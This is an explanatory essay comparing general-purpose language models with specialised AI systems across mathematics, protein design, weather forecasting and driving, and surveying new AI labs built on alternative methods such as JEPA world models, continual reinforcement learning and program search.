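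For example, the goal might be to show that X, where lines a and b cross, lies on a certain circle. The language model can propose a new point, X′, where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on line b, X and X′ must be the same point, so X is on the circle. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for its predecessor. Its formal language could not express another 12% of them, including problems about solid shapes and inequalities.

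Of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

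People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Several problems required contestants to find an answer and then prove it. For these, the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to generate hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

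Later work suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's strength came from the part people had designed by hand. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that a symbolic engine with points added at random could solve 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry. With some rules of thumb for choosing the points, it solved 28, and it took less than 20 seconds on each of the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025. A narrow system can be excellent and very fast when people understand a subject well enough to write down its rules.

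### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the gold-medal threshold. They read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without a proof checker. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Gemini explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them before answering.

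Both models had some specialised preparation. Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about the Olympiad. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that his company had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data, though *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), a blog post that collects the companies' statements, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's entry "isn't an IMO-specific model".

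The hints and past solutions seem to have mattered little. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a version without Olympiad problems or instructions could reach the same score. The training and the extra thinking time probably mattered a great deal, since the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%.

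The companies had therefore arguably trained a specialist inside a general-purpose model, but the specialisation came from the training data rather than the design. The developers did not have to build a search over proof steps or a language for geometry, and they could use the same methods to train the model on law or chemistry, provided they could judge the answers. Brown said that OpenAI's new techniques were meant for work that is hard to check. A long proof in ordinary language takes experts hours to grade, so in that respect it is more like a legal argument than a sum.

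The rise from 28 to 35 points is a poor measure of the general approach's advantage. The problems were different, and the mathematician Terence Tao warned that results depend heavily on the time allowed, the tools, the amount of help, and whether somebody picks the best of several attempts. Specialised systems had also improved. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system that proved five of the 2025 problems in Lean, and *Aristotle* (2025) describes another that reached gold-medal level. Both systems used a language model's informal reasoning to break problems into easier ones and kept a separate subsystem for geometry. The general-purpose models had caught up with the best specialised systems but had not yet beaten them.

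### Gaps in real proofs

Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most of a mathematician's work. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects unfinished proofs from 78 Lean projects. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the task is to replace it with a valid proof that fits the rest of the project. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 such tasks that each system solved, for some of the systems tested.

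| System | Type | One attempt | At least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 11.0 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General-purpose | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| Kimina Prover 8B | Trained for Lean proofs | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| A fixed list of standard tactics | No language model | 8.4 | – |

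The general-purpose models did much better than Kimina, but the comparison favours them. Kimina has only 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it to prove whole theorems, so filling a gap in somebody else's work differed slightly from its training. The general-purpose models compare less well with the last row, where a list of ready-made commands solved more tasks than Claude or GPT-5.2 did in one attempt.

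The best system ran a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 16 rounds, with specialised feedback on its errors after each one. It still failed some tasks that a different model, a specialised system or the list of tactics solved.

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the same idea further with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. They gave it tools for running Lean and searching libraries of known theorems, but did no training of their own. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. The specialised system AxiomProver also solved all 12, and Aristotle solved ten.

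The Claude-based agent solved only four problems without a component that drafted proofs in ordinary language, and 11 when Liu's team used Gemini 3 Pro for that job. It solved the last problem after they gave the central step to a separate agent, which could work on it without the rest of the proof. The general-purpose system thus matched the score of the specialised AxiomProver, but this hardest problem took it 34 hours and about $1,000 of computing, while AxiomProver needed less than nine hours.

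While formalising a recent research paper with two human experts, the agent also found that some of the statements it had to prove were wrong, and corrected them. A conventional prover can try to prove or disprove a statement, but it cannot work out what the author meant.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous mathematical result from a general-purpose model came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

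ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from a smooth estimate of how common they are. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

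VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Alpöge's strategy was to adapt an older argument that had settled a simpler related problem. He tried out ideas with Claude and steered it towards a promising setting. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, especially near the end, when it used mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered.

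The Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was released as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. The most specialised parts of the method were Lean and Mathlib, a large library of already formalised mathematics. Rubinstein (2026) checked the proof himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Other researchers soon produced a version of about 76,000 lines.

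This is very different from the contest problems that AlphaProof solved. Hubert and colleagues wrote that AlphaProof worked within a fixed library of known concepts and would need to build new theory to do research. The Riemann proof also needed unusual breadth. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A model trained on all of it has an advantage over a system trained mainly on competition questions.

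The proof is weaker evidence about what Claude can do by itself, because Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student and few users could have given the same guidance. Torres notes that, by contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. The two cases suggest that general-purpose models can do a lot of mathematics without expert help, but that an expert still made a difference on the hardest problem.

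In biology and meteorology a model has no proof checker to rely on, and must wait for a laboratory or the weather.

### Proteins, hurricanes and driving

In November 2026, OpenAI tested its models on designing proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus, and so might become drugs. Biologists usually use specialised programs for this. One of the best known, RFdiffusion, starts with randomly placed pieces of a protein and gradually rearranges them into a plausible shape that fits the target. A second program chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold helps discard poor candidates.

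In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could approach protein design by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. But specialised models helped to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the tests did not compare a general model with specialised ones.

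The success rate is respectable but not outstanding. Joseph Watson and colleagues reported in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) that 19% of their designs bound, also across five targets. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some targets are much harder than others and laboratories use different thresholds for binding. Still, nothing here suggests that a general-purpose model has made the specialised programs unnecessary. It adds the ability to plan the project, read the literature on a target, and decide which program to run.

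Hurricane forecasting remains a clear success for a specialised system. Google DeepMind's model learned from a reconstruction of past global weather and from records of thousands of tropical cyclones. The version released in 2025 generates 50 possible futures for a storm, up to 15 days ahead, so forecasters can see the most likely track and how uncertain it is. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools.

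In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the AI model with the center's official forecasts. Up to early September, its predictions of storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% better, and its predictions of storm strength were about as good. A language model could run this system or explain its forecast to a mayor, but training on novels and legal contracts seems unlikely to help it calculate wind speeds. Narrow systems are very well suited to problems with large amounts of consistent measurements and a precise target.

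Driving was also first tackled with specialised systems, and Waymo's cars still run on one. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

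One might expect that mistake from a narrow system. Most people understand what a police officer blocking a road is doing, even if they have never met this situation. Broader knowledge might help, and Waymo has tried to provide it. *EMMA* (2024), by Jyh-Jing Hwang and colleagues at the company, describes an experimental driving model built on Gemini that takes in camera images and plans the car's path. The model did well on standard tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time and could not use the cars' laser and radar sensors. It also took a lot of computation to run, and a car that has to react within a fraction of a second cannot wait for a large model's output.

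General-purpose models have in some cases matched or beaten specialised systems in mathematics, but specialised systems have done better on hurricanes. General-purpose models do best where the relevant knowledge is mostly written down and a problem may draw on any part of it. Specialised systems keep their advantage where the data are measurements, the output is always of the same kind, or an answer is needed very quickly.

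### Why scores on different tests rise together

Individual contests cannot show whether a model has one broad ability or many separate skills, but comparing many models on many tests can help. If the skills were unrelated, a model's mathematics score would be a poor predictor of its reading score. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century. They found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and called the common factor *g*.

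The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, then find the single weighted average of the scores that explains as much of the variation as possible. If there are four tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that they rank the models identically, this average explains (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 85%, of the variation. With no correlation, it would explain only a quarter.

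David Ilić found a factor of about this strength in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). It accounted for 85% of the variance in scores among 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues also found that one component explained about 80% of the variation in the scores of nearly 80 openly available models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

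Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and concluded that three factors fitted the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which tests researchers include and which statistical method they use, but the strong positive correlations between test scores appear in study after study.

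The common factor could reflect differences in spending rather than general intelligence. Suppose ten companies, some much richer than others, each train models in two unrelated skills, such as chess and translating Welsh, and divide their budgets equally between the two. The richest company will have the best model at both, and the correlation between the skills will be nearly perfect, even if training in chess never improves a model's Welsh.

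Real developers differ in this way. A company with more computing power usually also has more text, better-paid researchers and more training environments, and it uses them to improve everything its customers care about. A model may also score higher on several tests at once if their questions have leaked into its training data. Many of the models on leaderboards are slightly altered copies of the same few originals, so a sample of 1,232 models contains far fewer independent cases, and the pattern looks better established than it is.

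Ilić and Gilles Gignac considered this problem in a later study of 591 models. They asked in its title whether such correlations are "indications of artificial general intelligence or achievement", and left the question open. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had raised a similar difficulty about people in 1916, using dice to show that many small, independent causes can produce scores that look as if they have a single cause.

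In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second, weaker dimension in benchmark scores after general capability. Models at one end of it were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images, and Claude models were the clearest examples. Anthropic had concentrated on agents and code, so one would expect this pattern if scores partly reflect developers' priorities.

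Correlations alone cannot show whether a strong common factor comes from a single general ability or from many narrow skills that companies expanded evenly. The transfer experiments on mathematics and code are more informative, and they found real but uneven benefits in other areas. The common factor probably reflects both, but nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes in the largest models.

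### The case for many specialised systems

Some researchers think the search for one general model is a mistake even if it would work. The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and he called this Comprehensive AI Services. AI would increasingly automate the development of new services, so the range could expand until it covered everything people wanted done.

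On this view, the collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, though no single system would need to be. Drexler pointed out that engineers can separate learning a skill from using it, while people combine them. A surgeon has to learn with the same brain that later operates, but a company can train a system in one place and deploy a fixed product somewhere else. He also thought services would be safer. A circuit-design service with a limited task and budget is easier to test than an agent with broad goals, and customers mostly want a particular job done anyway.

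The best argument against separate services is that each has to learn the same things. Translating a contract, summarising it and answering questions about it all require an understanding of language and contracts, and teaching this to one model takes less training than teaching it to three. Companies usually built separate systems for such tasks when Drexler wrote, but general-purpose models have since replaced many of them.

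Gwern Branwen made another objection earlier, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). He argued that systems that choose their own actions will outperform passive tools, partly because they can decide what information to gather and what to learn from. Customers would also rather hand over a whole job than divide it into tasks and check each result. The popularity of coding agents supports his argument.

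This weakens Drexler's proposal less than it might seem, because he did not require each service to have its own model. Companies now sell the same general-purpose model as many limited products with different tools and permissions, so he was more accurate about how companies would offer AI than about how they would build it.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, revive the idea with small language models. They object to scaling partly because it uses so much electricity and water, and partly because they think large models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, which already have exact concepts and rules. Medicine and law mostly lack these, so the team wants to write them down first, for instance as a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug affects which enzyme.

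A program could generate training questions by following paths through the graph. If one link connects a drug to an enzyme and another connects the enzyme to a disease, the program can generate a question about how the drug might affect the disease, and the links supply the steps a correct answer should contain. A small model trained on many such questions would become an expert in its field. Belova and colleagues picture a "society" of these experts, with another small model that splits users' questions among them. To evaluate a new medicine, this model would send the chemistry to one expert and the legal issues to another, then combine their replies. Running only the experts needed would save energy, and some experts could run on a phone.

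The weak point is the coordinating model. A harmless-looking by-product of the medicine might matter only because an obscure rule bans it in products for children. The chemistry expert has no information about the rule, and the legal expert has none about the by-product. The coordinator must identify a possible connection before it can query them, which requires a fair knowledge of both fields. The harder it is to predict which knowledge a problem will need, the more general the coordinator must be. Alpöge and Claude, for example, could not have listed the relevant branches of number theory before they started.

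Writing down the concepts of every field would also be an enormous job, as the builders of Cyc discovered. Belova and colleagues rightly cite AlphaGeometry 2 as a success for their approach, but a few months after its description appeared, Gemini solved the 2025 Olympiad's geometry problem without a special language or symbolic engine.

Belova's team concedes that large models should do well in mathematics, so results like this cannot refute its position. A fairer test would use questions that span a field without exact rules, such as medicine, and other fields. The team would have to show that a society of small experts answers them better than one large model with access to the same knowledge graphs. If the two did about equally well, the small models' lower energy use would be a good reason to prefer them.

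## Companies founded on a different method

Belova's society of small experts would still consist of language models. Several well-known researchers want a bigger change. They have left large laboratories and founded companies on the view that scaled language models alone will not reach general intelligence.

| Company and founder | Stated aim | Method | Funding | Published results by late 2026 |
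|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI) | A safe superintelligence, as its only product | Secret | About $8 billion | None |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence (Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta) | Systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan | World models that predict compact representations | $1.03 billion | The main evidence dates from LeCun's time at Meta |
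| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind) | A superintelligence that discovers knowledge for itself | Reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, without pretraining | $1.1 billion | None |
| Ndea (François Chollet, formerly of Google) | AGI that learns as efficiently as people do | A search for programs, guided by a neural network | No figure given at its launch in 2025 | None at its launch |

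The three known sums total about $10 billion, a small fraction of one year's private investment in American AI but far more than any cognitive architecture is known to have received.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. He left the following year and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. At first he mainly wanted to escape commercial pressure, so the company promised to release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence.

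Sutskever's doubts about scaling later became more prominent. The Decoder (2025) reports his view that AI has moved from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research", because more data and computing power no longer guarantee progress. He thinks models generalise much less well than people do. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career and thinks today's models resemble the first.

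He won't say how SSI hopes to fix this. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that SSI has raised three rounds of funding and has roughly 50 employees, but has released no model, product or paper. The largest round came in July 2026 from Nvidia, which said it had seen some of the secret research before investing. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that a launch was days away. It also reported that unnamed experts speculated the model could update its own parameters while reading a document. No model had appeared by 25 November.

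SSI passes the tests of stated goal and organisation, since it has one aim and no customers to distract it. Outsiders know too little about its research to apply the method test. Sutskever does not seem to have given up on scale, since the Nvidia deal will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. He said in the announcement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026), which suggests that he disagrees with the frontier labs about what to scale.

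### Predicting a representation of what comes next

LeCun has been much more open about his method. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to continue a research programme he had been running there and at New York University. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts the value of his startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), at $3.5 billion before the new investment. The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says nobody expects it to have a product to sell for about five years.

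LeCun starts from the premise that much of what happens in the world is both unpredictable and unimportant. Suppose a video shows a cup sliding off a table, with a tree moving in the wind behind it. A viewer can predict that the cup will fall, but not where every leaf will be. A model that has to predict each pixel will use much of its capacity on the leaves. If a pixel is equally likely to be dark (0) or light (1), a prediction of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 gives 0.5. A model trained to minimise this error therefore learns to predict a grey blur. Language models avoid this problem by giving a probability to every possible next token, but there are too many possible next images to list.

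In 2022 LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns what the camera sees now (x) into a list of numbers. A second encoder, E′, does the same for what the camera sees later (y). A third network, the predictor P, receives the first list and any action *a* that the system takes, and tries to predict the second list. Training reduces the error

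‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one. No part of the system has to redraw the image. The encoders can therefore leave out the leaves and keep the position and speed of the cup, which are easier to predict.

#### How the representation can collapse

The encoders can also leave out everything. If they turn every image into the same list of numbers, such as all zeros, the predictor can answer with zeros every time and make no error, but the system has learned nothing. MuZero, which also predicts in a compressed form, is less exposed to this problem because its numbers must help to predict a game's score, while a JEPA that learns by watching video has no score to predict.

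Researchers have found several ways to prevent collapse. In one of the most common, training never adjusts E′ directly. Instead, after each step, the program moves every parameter in E′ perhaps a thousandth of the way towards the matching parameter in E. E is therefore trained to match a target that changes slowly and isn't adjusted to make the match easier. The all-zero solution still exists, but training rarely reaches it in practice, and theorists can only partly explain why.

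*VICReg* (2022), by Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun, is a more explicit method. It calculates the standard deviation of each number in the list across a batch of different inputs and adds a penalty if the result is below 1. If four clips all give 0.5, the standard deviation is 0 and the penalty is 1. If they give −1, 1, −1 and 1, there is no penalty. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by copying one useful number into every position, so VICReg adds another penalty when two positions rise and fall together.

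*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaces such devices with a single requirement that the representations of many inputs together form a round, bell-shaped cloud. The training program checks the cloud's shape along randomly chosen directions. A model that gave every input the same representation would fail this check, because its cloud would be a single point.

#### A robot that plans with representations

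The best evidence for the method so far is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of the hidden parts. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including its movements.

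The team set the arm a task by giving the program a photograph of the desired result. The program tried many sequences of movements in the predictor, chose the one whose predicted representation came closest to that of the photograph, carried out the first movement and planned again. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. The same kind of planning took about four minutes with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, and worked less well.

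This supports LeCun's claim that a planner does not need to imagine every pixel. But the arm needed photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final one, and the team had to look for a camera position that worked. The system is also far narrower than a language model. LeCun expects the same principle to work at higher levels, with one layer predicting the next half-second and another the course of a day. He has not yet shown that it can, or that understanding physical objects such as cups leads to understanding abstract things such as contracts.

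### Learning from a stream of experience

Silver shares Rich Sutton's objection that language models learn by imitating people. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an April 2026 profile, he uses the example of a society that believes the Earth is flat. A model trained on that society's writings would share the belief, and could find out that it was wrong only by acting on the world and seeing what happened.

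Ineffable Intelligence plans to skip pretraining. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company's seed round was Europe's largest. Four of the six "cofounders" worked with Silver at Google DeepMind. The agents will train in simulated worlds that the founders call "crucibles". In October, Silver predicted "extremely strong evidence" within a year that the company was on track. By late November, FutureSearch had found no technical papers or benchmark results from the company.

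The idea is much older than the company. Silver did his doctorate under Sutton at Alberta, and the two set out their shared view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to operate continuously over long periods instead of in separate conversations, and to learn from the measurable results of their actions instead of a person's opinion of an answer. For instance, a fitness assistant could learn over months from its user's heart rate and sleep.

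#### One step of learning

An agent of this kind receives an endless sequence of observations and rewards, and chooses an action after each observation. It keeps an estimate, v, of how much reward it can expect from any situation. After every step it compares its old estimate with what it now knows:

δ = r + γv(new) − v(old)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, so the agent raises its old estimate by a small fraction of δ and becomes more likely to repeat the action.

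Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor estimates its future reward at 10. It turns left, which costs it 1 unit of energy, and finds a shortcut from which it expects a future reward of 14. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the error δ is −1 + 12.6 − 10, or 1.6. If the robot adjusts its estimates by a tenth of the error, its estimate for the corridor rises to 10.16, and it becomes slightly more likely to turn left there. It has learned this before delivering anything and without being told which way to go. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and Sutton did much to develop it in the 1980s.

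Such an agent would make the same kind of adjustment on its millionth day as on its first.

#### The Alberta Plan

The most detailed version of this programme is *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. It lists 12 steps, though the three expect to work on several at a time:

- **Steps 1 and 2.** The agent learns continually from examples with known answers. At first people choose which features of the data it uses, and then it has to find useful features itself.
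- **Steps 3 and 4.** It learns to predict many aspects of its own future, and then to choose actions, still without stopping.
- **Steps 5 to 7.** The goal changes from a total in which distant rewards fade to the average reward per step, which suits an agent whose life has no natural end. Prediction, control and planning all have to work under this goal.
- **Steps 8 and 9.** In the first complete prototype, the agent learns a model of its world and plans with it. It then learns which possibilities are worth thinking about.
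- **Steps 10 and 11.** The agent sets itself subtasks, such as reaching a door. For each one it learns a skill, then learns to predict the skill's results, and uses those predictions to plan further ahead. It keeps the subtasks that prove useful.
- **Step 12.** The agent increases the abilities of a person or another agent.

This is about as close as anyone has come to the detailed plan that Voss and Jovanović demand. It has no separate step for language, because Sutton thinks a sufficiently good learner would pick up language as it would other things.

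The first two steps have proved difficult, even for a field that has built GPT-6. One well-known problem is that neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) that networks can also become worse at learning anything new. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. In an early version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler method with no hidden layers. The team largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values.

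Continual learning is therefore harder than leaving training running. Frontier labs mostly avoid both problems by freezing a model's parameters before release.

#### Starting from nothing

The AlphaGo programs are Silver's best evidence, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than the versions that had studied them. But every game of Go ends with a clear result, so even random moves produce a winner. An agent that presses random keys will practically never write a working program and earn a reward, whereas a pretrained model will occasionally succeed.

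A crucible could start with very easy problems and make them harder as the agents improve, or let agents compete so that each always faces an opponent of similar ability. Designing a rich enough crucible may be as hard as designing the agent. An agent might also master the science of a simulated universe and still know little about real chemistry. Ineffable has good reasons to think that its learning method can go beyond human knowledge, but none of its evidence yet comes from an environment as messy as the real world.

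### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning software Keras, thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he distinguishes skill from intelligence. Developers can give a system almost any skill if they supply enough rules, as with Deep Blue, or enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out most of his notation, it is the average over many tasks of

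difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If one program reaches club level at an unfamiliar board game after 50 games and another needs 5 million, they end up equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. The definition explains why Chollet was unimpressed by early language models, which had many skills but had been trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years.

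The formula is hard to calculate, because nobody knows how to count everything that a language model has already learned. Chollet therefore built a test, now called ARC-AGI, that tries to hold prior knowledge roughly constant. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. A solver sees a few examples and has to work out the rule. In this invented puzzle, 0 is an empty square and the other digits are colours:

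```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test
Input     2 2 0 0       2 2 0 0       0 0 0 3
          2 0 0 5       2 0 0 0       0 0 0 3
          0 0 0 5       0 0 0 0       6 6 0 3
          0 0 0 0       7 7 7 7       6 6 0 0

Output    2 2 0 0       0 0 0 0       ?
          2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0       7 7 7 7
```

After the first example, the rule might be to keep colour 2, the shape at the top, or the shape that isn't a straight line. The second example rules out all three. Keeping the shape with the most squares fits both examples, so the answer to the test is the block of four 6s with everything else empty. A person does this in seconds, but a program that has learned only from other puzzles may never have seen this rule.

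#### Searching for a program

Ndea, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, wants to solve such problems by writing a small program for each one. The program for the problem above might be "find the shapes, count their squares, keep the largest". Finding the right program is difficult because there are so many possibilities. With 100 building blocks, there are 10 billion five-step programs. If a neural network can narrow the choice to the five most promising blocks at each step, only 3,125 remain. The network provides something like intuition, and running each program on the examples shows whether it works.

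Language models can do a version of this too. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of ARC puzzles, while GPT-4o alone solved about 5% of a comparable set.

#### Scores over time

The original test resisted large models for about five years, and its successors have fallen much faster. These are some of the main results:

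| Test | System and date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first contest, 2020 | about 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview), December 2024 | 88% | about $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 96% | $7.17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 54% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 85% | $13.62 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best frontier model at launch, March 2026 | 0.4% | – |
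| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% (99.9% with its reasoning preserved) | – |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with rules that interact. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games and scores how efficiently a system learns them. The score for each level is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed divided by the number the system needed, squared, so a system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%.

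Chollet called o3's result a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks, though he did not consider it AGI. The fall in price is almost as important for his definition, since using o3 had cost thousands of dollars on puzzles that people solve easily. Within 14 months the price fell more than 600-fold while the score rose.

These gains came from the frontier labs, whose general-purpose models improved on tests that Chollet had designed to expose their weakness. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, also shows that a narrow system can earn a respectable score. Her 7-million-parameter network can do only the kind of puzzle it was built for, yet it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. A high score on one version is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. The rapid progress on three versions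 is stronger evidence, particularly the progress on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra had to explore.

### Is a different method more direct?

Every founder who has described their method has identified an ability that language models lack and explained how they plan to add it. LeCun wants AI to model the physical world, Silver wants it to never stop learning, and Chollet wants it to learn new skills from very few examples. This is a good reason to say they are pursuing general intelligence directly. The connection to general intelligence is less obvious when a frontier lab trains its model to make better slides.

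But the frontier labs are working on the same abilities. *Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes a network with a memory whose parameters change while the model reads, and change most when the text is surprising. AlphaProof had already adjusted its parameters during the 2024 Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a person or an agent can explore for several minutes. Unlike a JEPA, it produces every pixel, so the two laboratories are testing opposite approaches to modelling the world. Unlike the new companies, the frontier labs still have a useful model to fall back on if an experiment with memory fails.

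The new companies also face commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reports that Nabla, which makes software for doctors, will get first access to AMI's technology. Such a partner can provide realistic problems, but it may want a reliable tool for writing medical notes long before it wants a general intelligence. Globes writes that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress. A company could fall into Voss and Jovanović's Narrow AI Trap whatever method it uses.

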